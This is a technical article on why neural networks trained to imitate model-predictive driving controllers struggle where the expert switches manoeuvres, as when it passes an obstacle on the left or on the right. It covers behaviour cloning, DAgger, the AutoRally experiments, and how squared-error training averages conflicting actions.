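# Abrupt action switching in neural network driving controllers trained to imitate model-predictive control

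## How a driving network is trained to copy model-predictive control

Model-predictive control (MPC) controls a machine by optimising a short plan from the current state at every time step and applying only the plan's first action. Because this planning takes a lot of computation, engineers often train a neural network to reproduce the planner's actions and use the network instead. The network copies the planner poorly where the planner switches from one manoeuvre to another. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of a straight road. The best plan passes the obstacle on the left if the car starts half a centimetre to the left of the obstacle's centre line, and on the right if it starts half a centimetre to the right. The planner's steering therefore jumps from one direction to the other between starting positions a centimetre apart, but an ordinary network is a continuous function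 of its inputs and must pass through every steering angle in between.

### Planning by optimisation

An MPC controller needs a description of the car's state, a model that predicts the next state, a cost function, a set of constraints and a horizon, which is the number of steps it plans ahead. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup for following a path. The state is four numbers: the car's sideways distance from the path, its heading error, and the rates at which these two change. The model is the "bicycle" model, which merges the two wheels of each axle into one and predicts how a steering command will change the four numbers over one time step. The cost function adds up squared tracking errors, steering effort and changes of steering between steps. The steering angle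 and its rate of change have hard limits. The limits on the state are soft, so a plan may exceed them, but this adds a penalty to the cost function.

Leaving out the soft limits, the controller measures the current state $\bar{x}$ and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + V_f(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0=\bar{x}, \qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \qquad u_{\min}\le u_k\le u_{\max}, \qquad h(x_k)\le 0.$$

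Here $u_k$ is the steering command at step $k$, $N$ is the horizon, $\ell$ is the cost of a single step, $V_f$ is the cost of the plan's final state, $f$ is the model, and $h$ collects the limits on the state, such as the road edges. The value function is the lowest total cost achievable from $\bar{x}$. The solver returns $N$ commands, and the controller applies only the first. One time step later, it measures the new state and solves the problem again. Such a controller works in closed loop, meaning that each action changes the state it measures next, so it can correct its own errors but can also compound them.

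An obstacle adds a constraint to the optimisation problem, and the controller must choose which side to pass it on. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) uses an expert that solves one problem for every combination of left and right and compares the costs. The expert follows the lowest-cost plan, but keeps its previous choice if that choice's cost is nearly as low. With four obstacles, it solves 2⁴ = 16 problems per control period, which took 35.5 milliseconds on sixteen parallel processor threads.

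### Why engineers replace the planner

The usual reason to train a network to copy model-predictive control (MPC) is that the network computes each decision faster. In *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control for an Autonomous Vehicle*, Costa Vianna, Goubault and Putot (2021) simulated a small car moving at a constant 3 metres per second. Their MPC controller planned 20 steps ahead and needed 6.75 milliseconds per decision. A network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each needed about 6 microseconds, less than a thousandth of that. Over two laps of a virtual race track, the network's path stayed within 0.39 centimetres of the MPC controller's.

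For harder planning problems, MPC may be too slow to use. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026), the controller has to swing up and balance a pendulum on a motor-driven rotating arm as quickly as possible. MPC could guarantee only about 1.4 decisions per second, while its network copy could reach about 1,000 on a graphics processor. In simulation, though, the copy took a median of 1.62 seconds to bring the pendulum upright, compared with 1.35 seconds for MPC.

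How much time the network saves depends on how long the planner takes to run. In *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026), a network for voltage control took 5.3 microseconds per step, about 26 per cent less than the 7.2 microseconds taken by an MPC controller that looked only two steps ahead.

The other reason is that MPC needs an accurate estimate of the state, which on a vehicle can require costly satellite positioning and inertial sensors. The network can use different inputs from the planner. Engineers can pair each camera image with the action that the planner computed from its better sensors at the same moment, and train the network as an end-to-end controller that goes directly from image to action. The deployed car can then do without the expensive equipment.

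### Behaviour cloning, and drift away from the data

The simplest training method is behaviour cloning. The MPC controller, now in the role of the expert, drives or solves its problem from many sampled states, and the engineers record each input together with the expert's action. They then adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the mean squared error over the $M$ recorded pairs,

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\pi_\theta(x_m)-\pi_E(x_m)\bigr)^2,$$

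where $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the network's action and $\pi_E(x)$ the expert's. In a lecture on the subject, Ghezzi (2025), in *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC*, lists the absolute error and the Huber loss, a mixture of squared and absolute error, as common alternatives. All of these losses measure distance from the expert's action and ignore what the action leads to. As Vu and colleagues point out, two steering errors of similar size can have very different consequences when the car is near a sharp bend or an active constraint. Near a change of manoeuvre the squared error has a further defect, in that it rewards a compromise between the two recorded actions.

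A network with a low error on the recorded data may still drive badly, because the recordings cover only the states that the expert visited. A small steering error takes the car to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the network's next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes an example from the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning algorithm, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned controller often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position missing from its training data, and more recordings of the expert did not help.

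Ross and colleagues also state that if a cloned controller errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps of its own driving. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to ten errors, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not compound.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the engineers train a first network on the record.
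2. The current network drives, alone or sharing control with the expert.
3. For every state visited in step 2, the expert computes the action that it would have taken there.
4. These new pairs join the old data, the engineers train the next network on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

The network thus learns from the states that its own mistakes produce. The number of errors then grows roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert can recover from the network's mistakes within a few steps. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, cloning did not improve with more laps of data, but after 15 rounds DAgger had produced a controller that never fell off the track. An MPC expert suits DAgger particularly well because it can compute an action for any state, whereas human drivers find it hard to say how they would have steered when they are not in control.

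The T² figure counts each action as right or wrong, which suits button presses but not steering angles, because a network will practically never match an angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved a harsher result for continuous actions. In some control problems, the execution error of any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from recordings grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert is smooth and the controlled system damps out disturbances. This is a worst case constructed for the proof, and it assumes the learner does not know the system's dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that sufficiently varied demonstrations remove the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on this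 result and studies two interventions, executing several predicted actions in a row and collecting more exploratory demonstrations. Since the proof does not cover learners that can query the expert, it seems to strengthen the case for DAgger when the expert is an algorithm.

### The AutoRally car

The AutoRally experiments tested these ideas on a real 22-kilogram, one-fifth-scale off-road car. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) gave their MPC expert a GPS receiver and an inertial measurement unit that together cost more than 6,000 dollars. The network used one camera and wheel-speed sensors, which together cost less than 500 dollars. It had about 10 million parameters and converted a 160-by-80-pixel colour image and the wheel speeds into steering and throttle commands 50 times per second.

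The expert planned two seconds ahead, using a model of the car learned from 30 minutes of driving. Its cost function had four terms, which favoured the middle of the track and a speed of 7.5 metres per second and penalised sideways slip and large commands. For the track-position term, Pan, Cheng and colleagues surveyed the track's edges by satellite positioning and fitted a polynomial that is −1 on the inner edge, zero along the centre and +1 on the outer edge. They describe this in *Learning Deep Neural Network Control Policies for Agile Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, an earlier version of the same work.

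Pan and colleagues trained their network by minimising the absolute error, which they found less sensitive than the squared error to outliers on rough ground. They began with one minute of expert driving (3,000 samples) and added three one-minute rounds of DAgger. The expert chose the action with a probability of 60 per cent in the first round, 36 per cent in the second and 21 per cent in the third, and the network chose it otherwise. For comparison, they trained other networks on equal amounts of pure expert driving. Each controller then made three test runs, each meant to last one minute.

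| Controller | Training samples | Average speed (m/s) | Share of run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC expert | none | 6.05 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 3,000 | 4.97 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 6,000 | 6.02 | 51% |
| Behaviour cloning | 9,000 | 5.79 | 53% |
| Behaviour cloning | 12,000 | 5.95 | 69% |
| DAgger, one round | 6,000 | 6.02 | 100% |
| DAgger, two rounds | 9,000 | 5.89 | 100% |
| DAgger, three rounds | 12,000 | 6.07 | 100% |

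The cloned network with the least data finished its runs mainly because it drove slowly. The other cloned networks reached the expert's speed and then crashed. In the example that Pan and colleagues plot, the crash happened at a part of the track boundary that the expert had rarely approached. Three runs per controller is a small sample, but the gap between the two methods is wide and appears at every data size from 6,000 samples up.

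This evidence is indirect for the obstacle in mid-road, because none of the four cost terms concerns an obstacle and the expert never had to choose a side. Pan, Cheng and colleagues report in *Deep AutoRally* that the group did teach the car to avoid obstacles at 4 to 5 metres per second, but the expert there was a human driver, because a cost function that takes camera images as input is hard to write down. In *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (2018), a camera network copied MPC steering in the AutoRally simulator. When an obstacle it had not been trained on came into view, the network's estimate of its own uncertainty rose and the system handed control back to the expert. The AutoRally work is therefore good evidence that a network can copy MPC at speed, but it reveals almost nothing about how the network behaves where the expert changes manoeuvre.

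### Continuous, steep and discontinuous controllers

A controller is continuous if a small enough change in its input always produces as small a change in its output as one cares to demand. The Lipschitz constant attaches a number to this. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$|\pi(x)-\pi(y)|\le L\,|x-y|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$, or in other words the steepest slope anywhere in the controller.

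Suppose in the opening example the expert steers 10 degrees left from half a centimetre left of the centre line, and 10 degrees right from half a centimetre right of it. A continuous controller that matches both actions must change its output by 20 degrees within one centimetre, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 20 degrees per centimetre. To match the expert at two points a millimetre apart on opposite sides of the line, the controller needs a constant of at least 200 degrees per centimetre. A controller limited to 2 degrees per centimetre needs at least 10 centimetres to get from one action to the other. The centre line is the expert's switching boundary, and the strip around it where the network passes from one action to the other is the transition band.

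Two artificial neurons are enough to build such a ramp. The most common activation function, the ReLU, returns its input if this is positive and zero otherwise. Let $d$ be the car's offset from the centre line in centimetres and let positive numbers mean right. Then

$$\pi(d)=-10+20\,\bigl[\max(0,\,d+0.5)-\max(0,\,d-0.5)\bigr]$$

gives −10 degrees up to half a centimetre left of the line, +10 degrees from half a centimetre right of it, and a straight ramp in between. Changing the weight 20 to 200 and both offsets of 0.5 to 0.05 squeezes the ramp into one millimetre. The function is still continuous, and nothing in ordinary training forbids such weights.

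Larger networks are also continuous, because each layer multiplies, adds and applies a continuous activation. However, slopes can multiply from layer to layer, so ten layers that each double a difference enlarge it 1,024 times. Ghezzi describes a ReLU network as a division of the input space into flat-sided regions, with a linear formula in each, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. MPC problems with a linear model, a convex quadratic cost and linear constraints have solutions of exactly this form, so a large enough ReLU network can represent the expert without error. Steering round an obstacle lacks that structure, because the obstacle splits the free road into two passages.

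How closely a trained network approximates the jump depends largely on its training data. De Baecke and colleagues note that time-optimal control tends to switch between extreme actions, and that a smooth network needs dense data near the switching points to approximate it accurately. This is harder for an end-to-end controller because its input is an image. The AutoRally network received 38,400 colour values per frame, and a sideways shift of a centimetre may change them only slightly. To reproduce opposite actions for two such images, the network's output has to change sharply in response to small changes in pixel values.

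A controller that scores its options and takes the best one can switch actions abruptly. Lee and colleagues trained a network to predict which side of each obstacle their expert would choose. The network outputs one number per obstacle, and the sign of that number determines the side. Although the number varies continuously with the car's position, its sign flips when it crosses zero, and the proposed manoeuvre flips with it. If this changes the steering by 20 degrees, the slope between two positions on either side of the boundary is 20 degrees per centimetre when they are a centimetre apart and 200,000 degrees per centimetre when they are a thousandth of a millimetre apart. The controller therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant and is discontinuous in the strict sense, as is an MPC expert that compares the costs of passing left and right.

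Calling an ordinary network "discontinuous" loosely means that its output changes very steeply with its input. A controller that selects among options always carries out one of them, even if a tiny error can change which one. But when an ordinary network's input falls inside the transition band, it outputs a steering angle that belongs to neither manoeuvre. In the example above, that angle is zero on the centre line, which points the car straight at the obstacle.

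## Why the expert's chosen action jumps

### Problems whose best action never jumps

MPC with a linear model, a convex quadratic cost and linear constraints, which a large enough ReLU network can copy exactly, has no jumps at all. Ghezzi illustrates it with a double integrator, which is roughly a cart that the controller pushes along a line. The state consists of a position $p$ and a velocity $v$, and a push $u$ changes them in one time step to

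$$p^+=p+v+u,\qquad v^+=v+\tfrac12u.$$

The cost weights $p^2$, $v^2$ and $u^2$ equally. The push must stay between −1 and 1, and position and velocity between −5 and 5.

A version that plans only one step ahead is simple enough to solve by hand. If the final state has the same weights, the controller minimises $(p+v+u)^2+(v+\tfrac12u)^2+u^2$. This is a parabola in $u$ with its lowest point at $u=-(4p+6v)/9$. When that point lies outside the limits on $u$, the best allowed push is the nearer limit. Away from the limits on position and velocity, the control law is therefore

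$$u^*(p,v)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 4p+6v\le-9,\\ -(4p+6v)/9 & \text{if } -9<4p+6v<9,\\ -1 & \text{if } 4p+6v\ge 9.\end{cases}$$

The three formulas agree where they meet, and the Lipschitz constant is only about 0.8. Longer horizons produce more pieces. For horizons of 2 and 10 steps, Ghezzi plots the position-velocity plane divided into polygons, each with its own linear formula. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, notes that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of states and inputs.

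*Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression* (2021) restates the general result that if the quadratic cost is strictly convex, the best plan is a continuous, piecewise-linear function of the state, and the value function is continuous, convex and piecewise quadratic. The pieces of the plan therefore always join up, however many there are. A strictly convex cost is like a bowl with one lowest point. Changing the state slightly moves the bowl slightly, so the lowest point cannot jump.

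This argument does not hold when there is an obstacle on the road, because the free part of the road is then not convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, but the line from a safe position left of the obstacle to a safe position right of it passes through the obstacle.

### One obstacle, two plans

A simplified model of the obstacle in mid-road shows how large the jump is. It is an illustration and leaves out most of what a real car does. The car is a point that moves forward at constant speed and will reach the obstacle in $\tau$ seconds. Its offset from the obstacle's centre line is $y$ metres, positive to the left (the steering formula in the previous section counted right as positive). The obstacle extends $w=1$ metre to each side of the line. The expert chooses the lateral speed $u$ over the remaining time and minimises

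$$J=\int_0^{\tau}u(t)^2\,dt \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |y(\tau)|\ge w.$$

Suppose that the car is heading for the obstacle, so $|y|<w$. To pass on the left it must move at least $w-y$ metres sideways. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $(\int u\,dt)^2\le\tau\int u^2\,dt$, so a left pass costs at least $(w-y)^2/\tau$. A constant lateral speed achieves exactly this cost. The same reasoning applies on the right, and the two best plans are

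$$u_L=\frac{w-y}{\tau},\quad J_L=\frac{(w-y)^2}{\tau};\qquad\qquad u_R=\frac{-w-y}{\tau},\quad J_R=\frac{(w+y)^2}{\tau}.$$

Since $J_R-J_L=4wy/\tau$, the left pass is cheaper whenever the car is left of the centre line, and the right pass whenever it is right of it. The value function is the smaller of the two costs,

$$V(y,\tau)=\frac{(w-|y|)^2}{\tau}.$$

When a car is two seconds from the obstacle and one centimetre left of the line, passing left has a cost of 0.490 and passing right has a cost of 0.510, so the expert moves left at 0.495 metres per second. From one centimetre right of the line, it moves right at the same speed. As the two starting positions approach the line, the difference between the actions approaches $2w/\tau$, which is 0.5 metres per second when the obstacle is four seconds away, 1 at two seconds and 4 at half a second. The jump grows as the car nears the obstacle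 because the car has less time to cover the same sideways distance.

The expert's action does not normally jump during a drive. If the car starts left of the line and nothing disturbs it, each new optimisation returns the same lateral speed as the last, and the car moves steadily away from the line. The jump is between the actions chosen from neighbouring starting positions, and it occurs within a single drive only if something pushes the car, or its estimated position, across the line.

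### When the lowest cost jumps as well

In this example the value function is continuous even though the action jumps, because it is the minimum of two continuous functions. The two manoeuvres have the same cost, $w^2/\tau$, on the switching boundary. The slope of the value function changes from $+2w/\tau$ just right of the boundary to $-2w/\tau$ just left of it, which creates a kink at $y=0$.

Rawlings shows the same pattern in a problem without any constraints. The cost is a smooth function of the action with two dips, and a small change in the state raises one dip and lowers the other. At the state where the dips are equally deep, the best action jumps from one to the other, while the lowest cost stays continuous and only its slope jumps.

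The lowest cost can also jump when an option disappears. In another of Rawlings's examples, the allowed actions form two intervals. One runs from 1 to 3, and the other shrinks to the single action 0 as the state $x$ rises to 0, then is empty for any positive $x$. Once $x$ exceeds 0, a controller that was using the action 0 has to jump to an action of at least 1. Its cost jumps as well, even though the cost function is smooth and convex.

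The same can happen in the running example if the car has a maximum lateral speed of 0.6 metres per second and passing on the right, where the verge is rough, adds a penalty of 1. Two seconds from the obstacle, a car 0.2 metres right of the centre line can only just pass on the left, at a cost of 0.72. A car slightly further right cannot, so the expert must pass on the right at a total cost of 1.32. Both the action and the value function therefore jump.

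Allan and Rawlings (2018) show in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* that the value function is continuous where the set of feasible plans is bounded and changes continuously with the state, without suddenly gaining plans far from the existing ones or losing a whole region of them. They then work through a two-state system in which a control $u$ adds $u$ to $x_1$ and $u^3$ to $x_2$, and the controller must reach the origin in exactly three steps. On the curve $x_2=x_1^3/9$, the optimal plan applies $u=-x_1/3$ at each step. For positive $x_1$, no similar plan exists just below the curve, so the cost jumps. At $x_1=1$ it rises from about 0.90 to at least 2.7, excluding the cost of the initial state.

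The difference matters when a controller picks the wrong manoeuvre. At an ordinary switching boundary, that manoeuvre is almost as good as the right one if the car completes it, but where an option has disappeared, completing it may be impossible. Allan and Rawlings note that a continuous value function also guarantees MPC some robustness to small disturbances, although they prove that their own example is robust with a discontinuous one.

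### Obstacles, timing, goals and actuator limits

Tang and Hauser, in *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts*, attribute jumps in optimal plans to non-convexity, distinct homotopy classes and control switching. Two paths with the same endpoints belong to the same homotopy class if one can be bent continuously into the other without crossing an obstacle. A single obstacle in the middle of a road creates two classes, left and right. To choose between them, *A Distributed Model Predictive Control Framework for Road-Following Formation Control* (2016) assigns each obstacle to the nearer side of the road and rules out passing on that side. The car's position then no longer determines which side it passes on, but a small change in the estimated position of an obstacle near the middle of the road can still switch the side it is assigned to.

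Other road users can also move the switching boundary. Lee and colleagues kept the vehicle and one obstacle fixed and moved a second obstacle away from the first, widening the gap between them from 0.3 to 7.4 metres. Their expert's chosen action jumped from passing the first obstacle on the left to passing it on the right as the gap grew from 3.22 to 3.54 metres. The vehicle needs 3.4 metres to fit through, including its safety margin.

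Jumps can also occur between paths in the same homotopy class. In a drone problem that Tang and Hauser solved, the best path round a sphere switched from passing above it to passing below it as the starting point moved vertically. These paths are in the same class because, in three dimensions, one can be bent into the other by sliding it round the side of the sphere. The intermediate paths are feasible but worse under the optimization objective, so the optimum still jumps.

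With moving obstacles, the expert may have to choose between going first and giving way. Suppose a car is 20 metres from a crossing that a cyclist will block from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds from now. The car must average at least 13.3 metres per second to cross first, or at most 8 to cross second, and any average in between leads to a collision. A small change in the cyclist's timing can change which plan is optimal. In *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2024) represent this choice by adding time as a third dimension. A moving obstacle becomes a slanted column, and paths that pass in front of it or behind it go round different sides of the column. *Topology-Driven Trajectory Optimization for Modelling Controllable Interactions Within Multi-Vehicle Scenario* (2025) distinguishes interactions by whether a vehicle moves clockwise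 or anticlockwise round the obstacle.

A goal that repeats every 360 degrees causes jumps even on an empty road. A car that must turn round to face a given direction can turn left or right. If it faces almost exactly the wrong way, the choice may be between 179 degrees to the left and 181 to the right, and a two-degree change in heading can make turning right shorter. Tang and Hauser's vehicle problem has a goal of this kind, and so does their pendulum problem, where the pendulum counts as upright after any number of full turns.

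Bang-bang control, in which the best action is always at one limit or the other, produces a different kind of jump. Suppose a cart must stop at a mark as soon as possible and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. At 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres to stop, so the best action is full acceleration 2.01 metres from the mark and full braking at 1.99 metres. The action jumps across its whole range, but the two plans are almost identical, since the cart that is further away starts braking a few milliseconds later. The two plans for passing an obstacle differ more, because they end on opposite sides of it. A network that smooths the bang-bang jump will usually lose time or overshoot slightly.

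Bang-bang jumps are also easier to remove. They arise because the cost function counts only time and does not favour moderate actions. With a linear model, a fixed horizon and no obstacle, penalising the square of the action makes the problem convex and the control law continuous, as in Ghezzi's example. The same penalty does not prevent jumps when there is an obstacle. The running example minimises squared lateral speed and still jumps. For linear systems, *Discrete-Valued Control by Sum-of-Absolute-Values Optimization* (2015) studies a related problem, whose controls are designed to take only a few discrete values, and proves that its value function is continuous whenever the system is controllable.

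### The solver's starting guess

The calculations above assume that the expert finds the lowest-cost plan. Most practical solvers start with a guess and improve it step by step until no small change lowers the cost, which yields a local optimum. In the running example, both the left pass and the right pass are local optima for every $y$ between $-w$ and $w$. A solver that starts from a path on the left will usually return the left pass even when the right pass has a lower cost. As de Groot and colleagues point out, the starting guess then implicitly determines which manoeuvre the robot chooses, and if the guesses are inconsistent from one planning cycle to the next, the robot can switch repeatedly between manoeuvres.

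The solver's starting guess does not reliably determine which manoeuvre it returns. De Groot and colleagues found that a solver started in one homotopy class may not stay there, so they added constraints to keep it in that class. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that random starting guesses are inefficient because many lead to the same local optimum.

A short horizon can also create local optima. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025) simulated a point that had to go round an obstacle to reach a target, with time steps of 0.02 seconds and a horizon of ten steps. Ordinary MPC got stuck in a corner of the obstacle because the way out first led away from the target, and the benefit lay beyond the horizon. Adding a learned estimate of the remaining cost at the end of each plan allowed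 the point to reach the target.

Engineers commonly use the previous plan as the solver's next starting guess. This warm starting saves computation and tends to preserve the manoeuvre. Suppose the car in the running example starts just left of the centre line and a gust then blows it to 10 centimetres right of the line. With two seconds left, the right pass has a cost of 0.405 and the left pass 0.605, but a warm-started solver will probably still pass on the left. The action of such an expert depends on the car's past positions as well as its current one, so there is no fixed switching boundary at $y=0$.

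Lee and colleagues reduce this dependence by comparing the costs of all the manoeuvres. Their solver may still return a plan that satisfies the constraints but isn't the best on its side, so the comparison can contain small errors. In the running example, two seconds from the obstacle, an error of 0.005 in the cost difference would move the switching boundary by 2.5 millimetres.

### One recorded action per state, or several

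An expert that always finds the optimal plan has exactly one best action at every $y$ except zero, where two plans are equally good. Rawlings describes the control law at such ties as a map from a point to a set, so the solution there is set-valued in the strict sense. Recorded states almost never lie exactly on the line $y = 0$. The training data therefore contain one action for each state, and that action changes abruptly between neighbouring states on opposite sides of the line.

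When the solver's solution depends on its starting guess, the data can contain different actions for the same state over a wide region. Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, recorded such data from an MPC controller for a robot arm with seven joints. The arm can reach the same hand position in several postures, and obstacles divide the possible movements further. They gave the solver a random starting guess at the beginning of each 80-step episode and warm-started it afterwards. Each episode therefore tended to follow one solution, but different episodes gave different solutions for the same start and goal. They discarded the 5 per cent of solutions that ended too far from the target, but the remaining solutions still differed from one another.

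An expert that remembers its previous manoeuvre has the same effect. Lee and colleagues' expert keeps its previous manoeuvre unless the alternative's cost is lower by more than 20 per cent of the average of the two costs, or by more than 0.2 cost units if that average is below one. In the running example, two seconds from the obstacle, this rule would keep whichever manoeuvre the expert was already following anywhere within 10 centimetres of the centre line. Recordings of the executed actions would then contain both left and right passes throughout that 20-centimetre strip. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by training their network on the lowest-cost manoeuvre at each step, whether or not the expert had carried it out.

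Tang and Hauser also tried to record only the best solution for each state. They solved a first set of problems from many random starting guesses, then started each new problem from the solutions of its nearest neighbours and kept the best result. Each state therefore probably has a single recorded solution, though this is not guaranteed. More recordings can then show more precisely where the switching boundary lies, but if the data contain both manoeuvres for the same state, they only show how often the expert chose each one.

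## What the network learns between demonstrations of different manoeuvres

If the recordings contain both a left and a right pass for the same state, a network trained on the squared error learns an action between the two. If every state has only one recorded action, the network can copy the expert closely on both sides of the switching boundary, but its output still has to change from one manoeuvre to the other somewhere between the nearest demonstrations.

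### Squared error rewards the average action

Suppose the expert's recorded actions $a$ at a state $x$ vary from one recording to the next, with mean $m(x)$. If the network outputs $\pi$ there, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi-a)^2\mid x\bigr]=\bigl(\pi-m(x)\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(a\mid x).$$

This follows from writing $\pi-a$ as $(\pi-m)+(m-a)$ and expanding the square, because the cross term averages to zero. The variance does not depend on the network, so training can only reduce the $(\pi-m)^2$ term, which vanishes at $\pi=m(x)$. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derives this result for a flexible network with unlimited data and notes that the average of several correct answers is not necessarily correct. The remaining error is the variance of the expert's actions, which more data or a larger network cannot remove.

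In the running example, a car on the centre line two seconds from the obstacle can pass left at +0.5 metres per second or right at −0.5. If the recordings contain both manoeuvres equally often, a network that outputs zero has a squared error of 0.25 on every recording. A network that always passes left has an error of 0 on half the recordings and 1 on the other half, which averages 0.5. Training therefore favours the network that outputs zero, which drives the car straight at the obstacle.

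Unequal shares help less than one might expect. If a fraction $p$ of the recordings pass on the left, the mean action is

$$m(y)=p\,\frac{w-y}{\tau}+(1-p)\,\frac{-w-y}{\tau}=\frac{(2p-1)\,w-y}{\tau}.$$

If $p$ stays the same along the way, this action takes the car to an offset of $(2p-1)w$ when it reaches the obstacle. If 95 per cent of passes are on the left, the car arrives 0.9 metres left of the centre line, which is 10 centimetres inside the edge. A safety margin might make up for those 10 centimetres, but if only 60 per cent of passes are on the left, the car arrives just 0.2 metres from the centre.

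With the absolute error, which the AutoRally group used, the best output is instead the action taken in most of the demonstrations. Moving an output that lies between the two actions slightly to the left lowers the error on every left pass and raises it by the same amount on every right pass. If left and right passes are equally common, all outputs between the two actions have the same average error.

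*Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) tested the averaging on a problem with one state variable $x$ and one control $u$. The next state is $x^2-u^2$, and the cost is the sum of the squares of the current and next states. The best next state is zero, so both $u=x$ and $u=-x$ are optimal. Milios and colleagues sampled states between −1 and 1 and started the solver at random from one of the two solutions, so each appeared in about half of the recordings. Their network had two hidden neurons, enough to represent either solution exactly, but after behaviour cloning it output approximately zero for every state. The distance between its output and the nearest optimal action approached $|x|$ as the data grew. At $x=1$, an action of zero gives twice the optimal cost.

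The robot-arm recordings of Marquez Julbe and colleagues contained similar conflicts, which caused a network trained on the squared error to fail in most runs. It brought the hand within 20 millimetres and 5.7 degrees of its target in 10 per cent of 8,750 simulated runs with random starts and goals, compared with 93 per cent for MPC. On the real arm the figures were 13 and 88 per cent. Marquez Julbe and colleagues tuned the network to minimise its validation loss, and tuning it on completed runs might have improved its results somewhat. The data were adequate, since a diffusion model trained on them succeeded in about 96 per cent of the simulated runs. Such a model generates individual solutions instead of their average. Where one solution dominated the recordings, the squared-error network predicted it reasonably well.

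Not every robot task has this problem. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found few states with several distinct recorded actions in standard robot simulation benchmarks, and plain regression remained competitive there. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about how a cloned controller behaves in front of an obstacle.

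### When every state has one recorded action

An expert that always finds the globally optimal plan has no such conflicts, except exactly on the switching boundary. The mean $m(x)$ is then the expert's action, so the ideal fit jumps at the boundary, and a continuous network can only approximate that jump.

Let the two nearest demonstrations on opposite sides of the boundary lie a distance $g$ apart, with actions that differ by $D$. If the network reproduces both, the definition of the Lipschitz constant gives

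$$L\ge\frac{D}{g}.$$

If the network's output differs from each demonstrated action by up to $\varepsilon$, the lower bound on its slope falls to $(D-2\varepsilon)/g$. In the running example, two seconds from the obstacle, demonstrations one centimetre either side of the centre line differ by 0.99 metres per second, so a network that matches both exactly must have a slope of at least 49.5 per second somewhere between them.

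The bound does not determine where in the gap the change happens. The network could hold the left action almost as far as the right-hand demonstration and then switch within a millimetre without affecting its training error, because there are no recordings in between.

For very simple networks, theory predicts that the output follows a straight line between demonstrations of different manoeuvres. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) considers networks with one input, one wide hidden layer and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which learn a linear spline, a chain of straight segments. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) shows that a network that fits the data exactly with the smallest possible penalty follows the straight line between two points where the data bend in opposite directions. At a jump, the data bend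 upwards at one end of the gap and downwards at the other, so the transition band fills the whole gap. Where the data bend the same way at both points, the network may depart from the straight line, and *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) notes that it can overshoot. None of these results covers a deep network with a camera image as its input.

### What sets the width of the band

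More demonstrations near the boundary narrow the gap that contains it, but that gap tends to be wider than average. If 1,000 starting positions fall at random across a two-metre width, the average spacing is 2 millimetres, but the gap containing the centre line averages about 4 millimetres because the line is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. The number of samples needed also grows quickly with the number of state variables. On a regular grid over the four variables of a path-following controller, halving the spacing takes 16 times as many samples.

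Noise in the network's input sets a lower limit that more data cannot remove. The mean that the network learns is conditional on its own input, and the expert may have acted on better measurements, as it did in the AutoRally experiments. Suppose the network receives a measured offset $\hat y$, and the true offset is normally distributed around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. Away from the obstacle's edges, the ideal squared-error output is

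$$m(\hat y)=\frac{w\,\bigl[2\Phi(\hat y/\sigma)-1\bigr]-\hat y}{\tau},$$

where $\Phi(\hat y/\sigma)$ is the probability that the car is really left of the line. With $\sigma=5$ centimetres, a car that measures 5 centimetres to the left is really on the right 16 per cent of the time. Two seconds from the obstacle, the network learns to move left at 0.32 metres per second, where the expert would move at 0.475 from a true offset of 5 centimetres. A camera image that barely changes between the two sides of the line has the same effect.

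*Fourier Residual Networks Achieve Spectral Accuracy for Discontinuous Functions* (2026) describes a well-known tendency of gradient-based training to learn smooth features before sharp ones. Stopping training early, a common way to avoid overfitting, may therefore leave the band wider than the gap in the data. The same paper mentions ripples that can appear beside a sharp transition. A driving network with such ripples could steer too hard or too weakly just outside the band as well.

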